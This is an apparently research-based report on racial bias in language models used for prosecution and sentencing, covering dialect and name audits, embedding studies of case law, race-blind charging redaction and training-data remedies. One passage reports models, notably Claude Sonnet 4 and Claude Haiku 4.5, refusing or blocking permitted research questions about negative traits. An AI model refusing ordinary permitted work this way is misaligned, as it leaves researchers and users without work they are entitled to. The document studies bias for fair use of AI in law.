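Newer models still respond to dialect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026 and collected about four million yes-or-no judgments. One experiment changed only the name in 211 short biographies. The other used 35 pairs of short texts, with one text in each pair in African American English and one in Standard American English.

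Names made small differences, and not always to the disadvantage of Black people. On average, a Black name made a model 6.0 percentage points less likely to call someone self-disciplined and 1.2 points more likely to call them aggressive. Eighteen of the 19 models were more likely to call someone with a Black name aggressive, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of them. This agreement is some evidence of a real effect, but weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments would provide, because the models were given the same biographies and were probably trained on much of the same text.

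All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable, by 3.1 points on average. Törnberg suspects that developers trained their models against the best-known form of hiring bias and overcorrected. If so, an auditor who asked only about hiring would conclude that a model was fair, or even that it favored minorities, and miss the other stereotypes.

Dialect had much larger effects. When the text was in African American English, models were 30.5 points less likely to call the writer hireable, 14.8 points less likely to call the writer self-disciplined, and 15.3 points more likely to say that a message expressed anger. They were also 77.4 points less likely to describe the tone as professional. The gap in professional tone could partly reflect a model's knowledge of how employers see the dialect. Törnberg points out, though, that African American English has its own consistent grammar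 and that nothing in it justifies the penalty. The gaps for anger and self-discipline are harder to explain this way.

Törnberg's experiments involved no legal task. Officers mostly write their reports in standard English, so the dialect would appear mainly in quoted statements and in transcripts of interviews or body-camera recordings. A model asked to summarise such a transcript might describe a frightened witness as angry, or a calm suspect as hostile. Racial bias seems more likely to enter a charging memo this way than through the name at the top of the report.

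### Sentencing tests on newer models

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on decisions in ten fields. One criminal case involves a 28-year-old accountant with a clean record, arrested for possessing two grams of marijuana. The model must recommend diversion, probation or incarceration, first for James Smith and then for Jamal Washington. Across about 110 pairs of criminal cases, ten for each model, changing the name or race changed the recommendation 3.7% of the time. Trivial edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, changed about 5% of answers, so the test detected no effect of race.

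Cases like the accountant's may have been too easy, since almost anyone would recommend diversion for him, whatever his name. Basu and Chakraborty also built 200 pairs from the charges, ages and prior records of real defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS data, and GPT-5.2 changed its recommendation in 7.5% of them. The margin of error runs from 4.6% to 12.0%, so even this could be noise. But it fits the pattern in Baldus's Georgia data, where race mattered most in cases that could have gone either way.

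Basu and Chakraborty report how often the recommendation changed but not in which direction. A rate of 7.5% means 15 changes in 200 pairs. If all 15 were harsher for the Black defendant, that would be serious discrimination. If eight were harsher for the Black defendant and seven for the white one, the model would be inconsistent but would treat the two races almost equally on average.

Small tests also miss differences that would matter in a busy office. Suppose a model recommends either incarceration or release, its answer changes in a share f of pairs, and its incarceration rate is higher for one group by d. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly

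n = (2.8 / d)² × (f − d²)

pairs. With f at 5% and d at 2 percentage points, that is about 970 pairs. The 200 COMPAS-based pairs could reliably reveal only a gap of about 5 points. An office that used a model with a 2-point gap on 5,000 Black defendants a year would see about 100 extra recommendations for incarceration.

In the same COMPAS-based cases, details unrelated to race had larger effects, though Basu and Chakraborty tested each on only 50 pairs. Changing the source of a risk assessment altered 14% of recommendations. Switching the emphasis of the case between rehabilitation and reoffending altered 16%. Such sensitivity to wording could still produce a racial disparity if, for example, probation officers wrote about rehabilitation more often for white defendants.

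Sentencing tests on characteristics other than race don't always find that models treat minorities worse. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* collected 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models and found that heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. The gap appeared mostly in cases where sexual orientation was relevant to the story. This isn't direct evidence about race, but it is a reason to test for racial differences in both directions.

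In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases, and their sentences varied less than those of 123 retired judges. Consistent sentences can still be unfair, since a model that added a year to every Black defendant's sentence would also be consistent.

### Chinese judgments and simulated juries

The largest sentencing audit, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), uses Chinese cases. The researchers started with 1,100 real court documents and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's ethnicity, sex or wealth, or the judge's age. They tested 65 characteristics, which produced 177,100 versions of the case facts, and asked 16 models for a prison sentence. For each characteristic, they estimated how much changing it lengthened or shortened the sentence in the same case.

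The researchers made 96 comparisons per model. At a 10% significance threshold, about ten would look significant by chance alone, and 20 or more would do so only about 0.1% of the time if the tests were independent. In the main analysis, 14 of 15 models had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain. Demographic characteristics produced more significant results than other kinds of characteristics did. The defendant's wealth was among those that most often had an effect, with significant results in 10 of 13 models.

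This method counts significant effects without measuring how large they are, and the main result combines ethnicity with dozens of other characteristics. It shows that facts that should not matter affected the models' sentences, but it does not show that the models discriminated by ethnicity in particular. Most of the models were also small or medium-sized, and they were poor at the task, with sentences that were off by more than five years on average.

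Two of the study's findings are consistent with models learning the habits of past judges. When a characteristic affected a model's sentences, the direction tended to match what earlier research had found in Chinese courts, with lighter sentences for women and heavier ones for people registered as rural residents. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately also showed more bias. But the models' sentences also changed with facts that Chinese judgments rarely record, such as sexual orientation. Hu and colleagues conclude that the bias doesn't necessarily come only from court records.

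Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, invented 500 American criminal cases and had 20 models decide them as jurors with different political views. Each case had two possible defendants, one who fitted a stereotype and one who contradicted it. Nearly all the models were more lenient when the defendant's background was likely to appeal to the juror's politics. The cases were deliberately close, and on average the most common verdict accounted for only 64.5% of decisions.

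The two defendants differed in many ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of race. A model instructed to play a strongly conservative or strongly liberal juror may also be imitating the votes expected of such a person, which is a poor guide to what it would write as a prosecutor's assistant. Wu presents the simulation as a way for lawyers to rehearse a trial, but a lawyer who used it that way could adopt the model's assumptions about how people of different backgrounds judge each other.

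### Why the audits disagree

Much of the difference between these results comes from how each test reveals race. Developers can easily test and train against a stated race or a name like Jamal, but dialect is harder to spot. Törnberg gives this as the reason models favoured Black names on hireability but penalised African American English. This explanation also fits the gap Sun and colleagues found between open questions and word matching. The null result in the charging memos, where both name and race were visible, is therefore weak evidence about how models would treat a file full of quoted speech. Pulvino and colleagues noticed little change in the output when they left out race and gender, but they did not deliberately vary the dialect in the reports.

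Audits that use only names have given mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites one in which Black women's names drew the least favourable advice across 42 kinds of prompt, and another in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured names that sounded white and female. According to the same paper, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found no such differences in hiring, lending or medical triage, and none of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out striking results afterwards. They still caution against treating the result as proof of fairness, since the test could have missed smaller differences or the effects of other cues.

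In that study, asking a model to rank applications instead of rating them had effects as large as those of demographics. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) similarly found more dialect bias when a model compared two texts directly than when it rated each one separately. A prosecutor usually decides one case at a time, so separate ratings are the more realistic test of charging decisions. Comparison would be more realistic if an office asked a model to choose ten of thirty defendants for a drug programme.

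Scores are easy to average, which allowed Pulvino and colleagues to look for differences of about a point, but two memos with the same score can describe the defendant in very different ways. The researchers also analysed the text, mainly by searching for words connected with themes such as public safety. Their public-safety list included "order" and their rehabilitation list included "low", both of which can appear in a memo for unrelated reasons. Such searches could also miss a memo that made one man sound more threatening than another. Pulvino and colleagues cite a study by Wan and colleagues in which models writing reference letters described men and women differently in tone and choice of adjectives. Descriptions of defendants in charging memos could differ in the same ways.

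Another problem with forced choices is that models sometimes refuse to answer. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that refusals, especially by Claude Sonnet 4, limited the models' immediate usefulness to judges. In Törnberg's name experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed only about 70% of the judgments, partly because its safety filters blocked questions about negative traits. Researchers usually drop such cases, which hides a difference in treatment if a model refuses more often when the defendant is Black.

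An office could test a drafting tool by combining the better features of these designs. It could start with its own police reports, concentrate on close cases, and vary stated race, names and the dialect of quoted speech separately, so that one cue could not mask another. It would need at least several hundred pairs, repeated runs, and a record of refusals and of the direction of every change. It could also include cases that people have already judged. *Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025) did this by giving three models the sexual assault cases from an earlier mock-jury experiment, which varied the defendant's race and social status separately. The office could then ask lawyers who didn't know the defendant's race to read the paired memos and mark where one sounded harsher or left out a fact that the other included.

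## Are the oldest records to blame, and would leaving them out help?

If old court opinions taught language models their racial associations, a developer could delete every opinion from before 1990, say, and train again. How much this would help depends on the newer opinions as well as the old ones. Suppose a third of a dataset is old and has a racial gap of 20 points, while the rest has a gap of 14. If both parts have the same mix of Black and white cases, the gap in the whole dataset is

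(1/3 × 20) + (2/3 × 14) = 16 points

Deleting the oldest third of the records reduces the gap to 14. If the newer records also had a gap of 20, deleting the old ones would not change the gap, however bad they were.

Researchers have run a version of this test on American case law, though they measured associations between words instead of gaps in charging.

### Word embeddings and the association test

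A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A training program adjusts the numbers until words that appear near similar words have similar lists. "Burglary" and "robbery" get similar lists because judges use them in similar sentences. To compare two words, researchers treat each list as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

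In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan turned this into the Word Embedding Association Test. They adapted it from a psychological experiment that times how quickly people sort words into paired categories. The test needs two groups of names and two lists of words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each name w gets a score

s(w) = average cosine with the pleasant words − average cosine with the unpleasant words

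and the effect size is

d = (average s for white names − average s for Black names) / standard deviation of s across all the names

The effect size, d, runs from −2 to 2, and 0.5 is a medium effect. In an invented example, two white surnames score 0.10 and 0.06, and two Black surnames score 0.02 and −0.02. The averages differ by only 0.08, but the standard deviation is about 0.05, so d is about 1.5. A large d therefore means the two groups' scores hardly overlap, even if the differences in cosine are small.

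In *Racial bias in legal language*, Rice, Rhodes and Nteta (2019) applied this approach to more than one million state and federal appellate opinions. They found that Black names were more closely associated with negative words, and white names with positive ones. They analyzed all the opinions together, so their results don't show whether the oldest ones were responsible.

### Dropping the older opinions

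Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022) studied that question in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*, using over 12 million American legal opinions, the earliest from 1650. Judges usually give a person's full name once and then use the surname, so the researchers replaced the first names in the original test with surnames that belonged overwhelmingly to one racial group in the 2010 census.

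They also replaced the everyday words with legal ones. One test compared favourable words such as "honorable" and "industrious" with unfavourable ones such as "meritless" and "erroneous". Another compared words for granting a request with words for denying it.

Matthews and colleagues then trained new embeddings on opinions from seven date ranges, which started in 1865, 1896, 1930, 1954, 1968, 1980 and 2000 and all ended in 2020. If the oldest opinions were the main cause, the racial associations should have weakened sharply as the starting year moved forward.

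Black and Hispanic surnames had moderate to large negative associations, compared with white surnames, in every date range. Leaving out older opinions shrank the effect slightly for the favourable and unfavourable words, but left it about the same for the granting and denying words. For Asian and Pacific Islander surnames, the negative association with denial was strongest in the 2000–2020 opinions, which include no old cases. Matthews and colleagues concluded that a cut-off date is not an effective remedy.

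Every date range includes the recent opinions, so this is a good test of deleting old opinions, but it doesn't reliably show whether they were more biased. *Racial Bias Trends in the Text of US Legal Opinions* (Jinturkar, 2023) compared periods more directly, using over 6 million cases from 1860 to 2009. It found racial bias in nearly all periods and regions, and no evidence that the bias was higher before 1950 than afterwards. This comparison groups the 1970s with the 2000s, so it can't isolate the decades that matter most here.

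Embeddings can detect historical change when it is large enough. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), "hysterical" was among the five words most associated with women in 1920 but not among the top 100 in 1990. So it is unlikely that the racial associations look so stable only because the method is insensitive.

Part of the reason could be that newer opinions quote older ones. If so, old opinions could be partly responsible for an association that remains after they are deleted.

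### What the scores measure

The granting and denying test doesn't measure who won. Its "grant" list includes "affirmed", though a defendant loses when an appeals court affirms a conviction, and its "deny" list includes "vacated", though a defendant wins when the court vacates it. The embeddings also give each surname a single list of numbers, whether it belongs to a defendant, a victim, a lawyer or a judge.

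Even a real link between a group's surnames and denied requests would not prove discrimination. If courts deny most petitions from prisoners, and a group has more people in prison, its surnames will appear more often near the word "denied", even when judges treat every petition alike.

A more basic criticism is that the test can fail to distinguish rare names from disliked ones. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words. A rare name can therefore end up near negative words even if nobody wrote anything bad about the people who have it.

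van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, showed how much this can matter. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and calculated an anti-Black association score for each area. The scores were correlated with five other measures, including surveys of racial attitudes and residential segregation. Some of the correlations ran the wrong way, with lower anti-Black scores in areas where white residents expressed more racial resentment.

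When the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to white names, none of the five relationships remained statistically significant. The correlation with implicit racial bias, for instance, fell from 0.23 to 0.06. The choice of words can also distort the test. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) showed that a researcher can make the same word look associated with men or with women by choosing the comparison words.

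It is unclear how much this weakens the findings about case law. Matthews and colleagues required nearly all their surnames to appear in at least 300 opinions, which excludes the rarest names, but they describe no step to match the frequency of Black and white surnames. If Black surnames were rarer in every date range, that alone could have kept the scores steady. But their white surnames include uncommon ones such as Crisco and Bjorklund, so the difference in frequency may have been small.

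Rarity also doesn't easily explain the results for Asian and Pacific Islander surnames. These surnames were equally rare in both tests, yet they were strongly associated with pleasant everyday words but also with unfavourable legal words. The scores probably reflect something about how judges use these names, but it would be unwise to read much into their exact size or into small changes between date ranges.

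### From embeddings to working systems

These embeddings are much simpler than a modern language model. They store one fixed list of numbers for each word, while a modern model computes a new representation from the surrounding text, so it can distinguish a defendant named Washington from the state. Later training can also weaken or hide an association the model has learned.

Association scores don't reliably predict bias even in simple systems built directly on embeddings. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) raised or lowered the bias in embeddings, then used them in programs that detected hate speech or identified whom a pronoun referred to. They tested whether the scores correlated with differences in how the programs treated different groups. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no correlation or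 a negative one in most conditions.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two kinds of measure had often covered different biases. When they matched the words used in both, they found that bias in the word embeddings had moderate to high correlations with some measures of the programs' behaviour and little or no correlation with others.

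Matthews and colleagues suggest that a program for predicting the outcome of motions might undercount successful ones in a diverse area, and that a lawyer who relied on it might then advise a client to settle a case worth fighting. But they tested only the embeddings and left the behaviour of such programs to future work.

### Tracing bias to particular documents

None of the work on court opinions identifies which opinions create an association. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, developed a way to identify which documents do, and tried it on New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007. They measured how strongly word embeddings trained on those articles associated men with science and women with the arts.

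The researchers mathematically estimated each article's contribution, meaning how much the score would change after deleting it and retraining the model. Retraining separately for each article would have taken far too long because there were so many. They checked the estimates by deleting groups of articles and retraining, and the results closely matched the estimates.

Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, less than 1% of the collection, lowered the score in one type of embedding from 1.35 to 0.11. Removing articles at random had very little effect. Across the newspaper and a second collection from Wikipedia, 38 of 40 targeted deletions changed the scores significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random ones.

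The association nearly disappeared when the researchers removed specific text and changed nothing else, which is good evidence that this text caused it. But the articles removed were seldom openly sexist. They included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, almost all men. An article about unequal pay and recognition for women in astronomy reduced the association.

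If case law works the same way, an opinion's date is a poor guide to its influence. A routine opinion from 2015 that mentions a Black defendant only in connection with a violent crime could strengthen a racial association, and a civil rights ruling from 1967 could weaken it. A developer could test this by applying the method to case law and adding up the estimated contributions by decade.

Some of the large fall in the score may have come from shifting a few rare words. Articles that used rare test words, such as "astronomy" and "hers", had an outsized influence on the score, and deleting 0.07% of the articles could reverse it. A second measure of bias did move in the expected direction, though. The experiment concerned gender in newspapers, and a racial association spread across millions of court opinions could be harder to remove.

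### Models trained only on old text

Some developers now train language models only on text from before a chosen year. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call these "vintage" models. Their own, Talkie, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930, including case law. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a smaller model with an earlier cut-off. It gave descriptions of events after its cut-off year a lower probability than descriptions of earlier events, while a modern model's probabilities changed little across the years.

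In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked 240 participants to predict the moral judgments of either Talkie or a modern GPT model. People tend to believe that past societies were more moral than today's, and this belief weakened more in the Talkie group than in the GPT group. One plausible reason is that some of Talkie's judgments struck participants as worse than modern ones. However, Yakura and colleagues point out that the models differ in more than their cut-off dates, since Talkie is also much smaller and less capable.

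The experiment is indirect evidence that a model trained only on old text can pick up old attitudes. Modern models learn from a large mixture in which old text is a small part. Court opinions from the 1960s to 1980s, for example, probably made up only about half of one percent of the Comma models' training mixture. Such a small share could still matter, since Brunet and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of articles produced most of the bias they measured.

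Fine-tuning a model on old documents gives them more weight. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on books to trace the biases of different eras.

The same design would suit criminal records. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on a prosecutor's office's files from 1975 and another on its files from 2015, then give both the same current police reports, varying only the suspect's race. If the 1975 copy's output showed a wider racial gap, and the two sets of files were otherwise comparable, that would be direct evidence that the older records caused the difference. None of the experiments above used criminal case files, so they don't show how large such an effect would be.

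### What a cut-off date would remove

American courts follow precedent, so they can decide a new case based on an old opinion. *Miranda v. Arizona*, which requires police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody, dates from 1966. *Batson v. Kentucky*, which forbids prosecutors to exclude jurors because of their race, dates from 1986. A model trained without pre-1990 opinions could learn about these rulings only from later descriptions. That could make a drafting tool worse at spotting legal flaws in a police report, something the model in Pulvino and colleagues' experiment already did poorly.

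Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) decided to keep such material in the Pile of Law, their 256-gigabyte collection of legal text from 35 sources. They checked the data for Social Security numbers but otherwise left it largely unfiltered, so any racist language stayed in. In *Pile of Law*, they argued that old rulings "may continue to bind future parties" and that legal models must understand civil rights cases even though these refer to unjust laws. They also wanted researchers to be able to study how filters handle this kind of text.

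Their own tests show why a filter can't easily replace a cut-off date. They ran quotations from Supreme Court opinions through four programs that estimate how likely a passage is to be toxic, meaning abusive or offensive.

| Case quoted | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
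| *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

The *Dred Scott* quotation denies that Black descendants of enslaved people can be citizens. The *Loving* quotation comes from a law against interracial marriage, which the Court quoted to strike it down. All four programs rated the *Loving* quotation more likely to be toxic than the *Dred Scott* one. A developer who used Toxigen to discard everything scoring above 0.6 would lose both civil rights cases and keep *Dred Scott*.

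In civil rights cases, the share of sentences the programs flagged rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when courts were dismantling legal segregation. Henderson and colleagues think this is because judges quoted racist laws before overturning them. The ratings also depended on how much text the program received at once. Adding two sentences on either side of a flagged sentence lowered its toxicity score by more than 50 percentage points, even for some plainly offensive passages.

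Precedent is a reason to keep old opinions but not old case files, because a prosecutor's charging decision from 1975 binds nobody today. An office that fine-tunes a charging model could leave out its oldest files without losing any law, and the charges in them may rest on statutes that no longer exist. A cut-off date is therefore much more reasonable for case files than for opinions, but it could only reduce the racial gap to the level in the newer files.

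### Other places the bias could come from

Web pages are an alternative source. Matthews and colleagues compared their legal embeddings with embeddings trained on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. In the original test, which used first names and everyday words, the racial effect was larger for the web text (1.41) than for the opinions (0.88).

The web result shows that a program can learn a strong racial association without any special collection of court opinions. It doesn't prove that the web is more biased than the courts, because the two sets of embeddings came from different training methods. The score on a harmless control test, which checks whether flowers seem more pleasant than insects, also fell by a similar proportion, from 1.50 to 0.97.

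*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* reports dialect associations even harsher than the attitudes researchers recorded in the 1930s. These associations may not have come from documents of that age, since people still post old stereotypes online and may write things there that they wouldn't say in a survey.

Törnberg found the dialect penalty in models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China, so one company's training methods can't explain it. Web text that all nine collected could explain it, but they may also have all used the same free case law.

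Cleaning the web text could add to the problem. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that hate-speech detectors can wrongly flag African American English. A developer who used one to filter training data might delete ordinary writing by Black people and keep more of what others wrote about them. Training after pretraining can also introduce a skew, as it did when one version of OLMo began to overrepresent women in most occupations.

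Separating these sources would require training two otherwise identical language models, one with pre-1990 opinions and one without, and comparing the memos they write from the same police reports. A university could try this with a small model and the Common Pile's public data. It would need to replace the deleted opinions with an equal amount of recent case law. Otherwise, the second model would have less legal text to learn from, and any difference between the memos might be due to that rather than the opinions' age.

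## Does removing race from the text remove the pattern?

An office can remove race from the documents it uses instead of discarding old ones. Since January 2025, California has required prosecutors to make a first decision in criminal cases, with some exceptions, without knowing the race of anyone involved.

The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) require software, or staff who are not charging the case, to remove the stated race or ethnicity, names, and skin colour or complexion of suspects, victims and witnesses. A prosecutor reads the redacted version and records only whether to bring any charge. The same prosecutor then reviews the full file and makes the actual charging decision. If the two decisions differ, the prosecutor must record why.

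The law is narrower than the phrase "race-blind" suggests. The Commission on State Mandates found in *Race-Blind Charging* (2026) that offices have to redact only the narrative part of the police report. Prosecutors also choose the specific charge in the second review, when they can see everything. Under this law, prosecutors in the 1975 heroin case would have chosen between simple possession and intent to distribute at that stage.

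### How bc2 redacts a report

Half of California's 58 counties use bc2, a free program from researchers at New York University and Harvard. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, who built the program, describe how it works and test it in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026). Their evaluation is therefore not independent.

bc2 first converts the report, which may be a poor scan, into plain text. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then picks out the passages of ordinary prose and, in a separate request, replaces race-related details with placeholders such as "Victim 1" or "Street 1". Because a language model can alter or invent facts, bc2 compares the result with the original and tries again if too much has changed outside the placeholders. bc2 also removes more than the law requires, including hair and eye colour, hairstyles, addresses, neighbourhoods and the names of businesses.

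To test bc2, Walia and colleagues collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states through public records requests. They excluded short narratives and reports that police had already masked for release, which left 1,067. A newer model, GPT-5.5, searched the redacted narratives for anything bc2 had missed. A person then reviewed about 100 documents so the researchers could correct for GPT-5.5's mistakes. A single missed name in a long narrative counted as a failure.

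Redaction reduced the share of narratives containing something the law says prosecutors must not see from 98.2% to 3.3%. The failure rate was 6.7% when the test also covered locations, which bc2 removes although the law doesn't require it. An early version had failed on 30.0% of narratives, partly because it missed abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman. The researchers fixed such errors using the same reports they used to measure the improvement, so the failure rate may be higher than 6.7% on reports from elsewhere.

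Prosecutors completed race-blind reviews of at least 119,030 cases with bc2 in 2025. Their offices reported incomplete redaction in about 0.7% of processed reports, but prosecutors can report only the errors they notice. Contra Costa County recorded 678 such errors among the 17,933 cases it sent for review, while San Luis Obispo County recorded two among 10,737. The gap probably reflects differences in how carefully the offices tracked errors as well as in how well the software worked.

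In the counties that gave reasons for failed reviews, prosecutors said about 3,700 times that they already knew about the case or had seen identifying information. They cited missed redactions less often, about 1,100 times.

### Guessing race from a redacted report

Even a perfectly redacted report can contain clues to race. To measure them, Walia and colleagues took 1,445 reports that involved one arrestee and stated that person's race. They had another language model, Grok 4.3, rate how strongly details such as clothing, work, vehicles, social groups and ways of speaking suggested a non-white arrestee. They then used a regression to predict the arrestee's race from these ratings.

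The researchers scored the predictions by AUC. Suppose someone picks two reports from the same county, one about a non-white arrestee and one about a white arrestee. The AUC is the chance that the regression gives the first report the higher probability of being about a non-white person. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full narrative | 0.821 |
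| What remains after the redactions California requires | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's redactions | 0.627 |
| Basic facts only, such as the alleged offence and the county's population | 0.529 |

The last row is a practical minimum, because a prosecutor has to know the alleged offence and already knows the county. California's rule leaves the AUC 0.173 above that minimum, and bc2's extra redactions remove 0.075 of that excess, or 43.1% using unrounded figures. California's rule removes about 41% of the full narrative's signal above the minimum, while bc2 removes about 66% and leaves about a third.

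These figures assume that each method removes every detail it should, because the researchers dropped all the ratings for those details. The table may therefore understate how much signal survives redaction. It may also overstate it, because Grok rated details such as clothing in narratives that still contained names, and the names may have influenced those ratings.

In an earlier test, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, asked a human expert to read narratives redacted by an older program and estimate the chance that each case involved a Black person. The expert's AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.63 for a statistical model given only the alleged offences. The task was different, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with those above, but here too the text revealed somewhat more about race than the offences alone did.

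### Does blind review change who is charged?

The 2021 study also tested race-blind review in a large district attorney's office, where it barely changed charging rates, either overall or by race. However, the office's earlier decisions had shown little evidence of discrimination, so there may have been nothing for redaction to correct. The result doesn't show what would happen in an office that did discriminate.

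A much larger experiment should be more informative. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023), in *Blind Justice*, registered a plan to randomly assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to blind or ordinary review. If Black and Hispanic arrestees' charging rates were 2.75 percentage points higher and blind review removed 90% of that gap, the trial would have about an 81% chance of detecting the effect. They also planned to check whether prosecutors who see only placeholders feel less empathy and charge more people of every race. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently concluded, but gave no results.

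Walia and colleagues also suggest that in a county where most arrestees belong to a disadvantaged group, a prosecutor might assume that every redacted suspect does too. The prosecutor would then treat everyone equally, but perhaps too harshly.

### What a model reads and what it learns from

An office could run bc2 on new police reports before giving them to an AI drafting tool, which then could not respond to a name or a stated race. But bc2 leaves quoted speech largely intact, because a prosecutor may need a witness's exact words. In Törnberg's experiments, African American English affected models' judgments much more than names did, so this kind of redaction could leave the stronger cue in quoted speech.

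Redacting a model's training files is a different step, and it doesn't change the recorded charges. In the earlier example of 2,000 drug arrests, the office charged 60% of Black arrestees and 40% of white arrestees with felonies for identical behaviour. If redaction removed every trace of race, the model would predict a felony for 50% of each group. The racial gap would be gone, but the extra charges against Black arrestees would still raise the average. If 40% was the right rate, the model would predict felonies too often for both groups.

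In practice, proxies such as neighbourhood would preserve part of the gap, 7.2 points in this example. A model may also combine weak clues better than a busy prosecutor, since it has trained on far more text than any person could read.

Redacting the training files also doesn't erase what a model learned in pretraining. If the office fine-tunes a model on redacted files and then gives it new reports with names in them, the names can still trigger associations from pretraining, so the office would have to redact the new reports too.

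### Measuring a disparity without race

An office that deletes race permanently can no longer check whether it treats racial groups differently. Suppose the office in the example had done so, and an auditor used the two neighbourhoods as a substitute for race. The felony rates there were 56% and 44%, so the auditor would find a gap of 12 points, even though the charges were unchanged and the true racial gap was still 20 points.

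It is better to hide race from the person or model making the decision and keep it in a separate file for researchers. California does part of this. Its guidelines tell counties to make anonymous data on the process available for research, including the race of suspects whose charging decision changed between the two reviews or whose case could not go through blind review. As worded, the guidelines don't ask for a suspect's race when the decision was the same in both reviews, so a researcher with only the required data could not calculate charging rates by race.

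### Changing the training data in other ways

Developers can also keep race in the training files and try to stop the model from learning the disparity. One method is reweighting, which makes some cases count more than others in training. The weight for each combination of race and outcome is

weight = expected number of files / actual number of files

where the expected number is what the office would have if race and outcome were unrelated. In the example, half of all 2,000 arrestees faced felony charges, so the expected number of felony files for each group is 500. The actual numbers were 600 for Black arrestees and 400 for white arrestees. A felony file therefore gets a weight of 0.83 if the arrestee was Black and 1.25 if the arrestee was white. The non-felony files get the opposite weights. Both groups now have a weighted felony rate of 50%, in each neighbourhood as well as overall,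 so the address no longer helps to predict the charge.

Another method adds a copy of every file that changes the race but keeps the charge. Each set of facts then appears with the same charge for both races, which teaches the model that race doesn't affect the charge. This could help more than deletion if the model will later read unredacted reports. But if the copies keep the original address, the model can still learn to associate Northside with more felonies.

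A third approach corrects the labels. Lawyers could reread the old files without knowing anyone's race and record the charge they think the facts supported. This is slow, and the old files often lack the facts a reviewer would need, but it is the only one of these methods that checks whether a particular charge was right. California's blind first reviews might eventually supply labels of this kind, though they record only whether to charge.

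The other invented example, the 200 heroin arrests, shows the limits of all these methods more clearly. In that example, one rule applied to everyone, and the 30-point racial gap came from unequal prior convictions. The table shows the racial gap that would remain in the predictions of a model that learned perfectly from the changed data.

| Change to the training data | Similar people charged differently | Same rule, unequal prior records |
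|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | 30 points |
| Delete race | 7.2 points | 30 points |
| Add race-swapped copies | 7.2 points | 30 points |
| Reweight by race and charge | 0 points | 30 points |
| Correct the labels to one standard | 0 points | 30 points if the standard still counts priors in the same way |

In the second case, only a new standard helps, because every file follows the same rule. If biased policing produced the difference in prior records, the office has to decide how much a prior conviction should count, because adjusting the data for race cannot settle that question.

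Race-swapped copies raise the same problem in a different form, because a developer must decide whether a copy of a Black man's file should keep his address and prior record. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025), which concerns programs that analyse networks, objects that flipping an attribute on its own assumes it has no influence on anything else. The result can be a person who doesn't exist in reality. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) uses charging as its example and argues that researchers can also meaningfully compare people whose other characteristics differ along with race. Choosing a comparison therefore means deciding what counts as an effect of race, and a developer who swaps only the name has made that decision, perhaps without noticing.

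Few studies have tested these methods directly on charging decisions. The closest recent work, *PROSE* (2026), addresses bias towards guilt, rather than racial bias, in programs that predict court judgments. It uses a language model to rewrite cases so that the facts no longer support the charge, for example by adding self-defence in a way that fits the original people and events. The model must not use phrases such as "not guilty", because the program could then learn the phrase instead of the law. A similar method could supply some of the dismissals missing from prosecutors' files and might reduce the lean towards prosecution that Pulvino and colleagues found, but the invented cases would carry the writing model's own assumptions.

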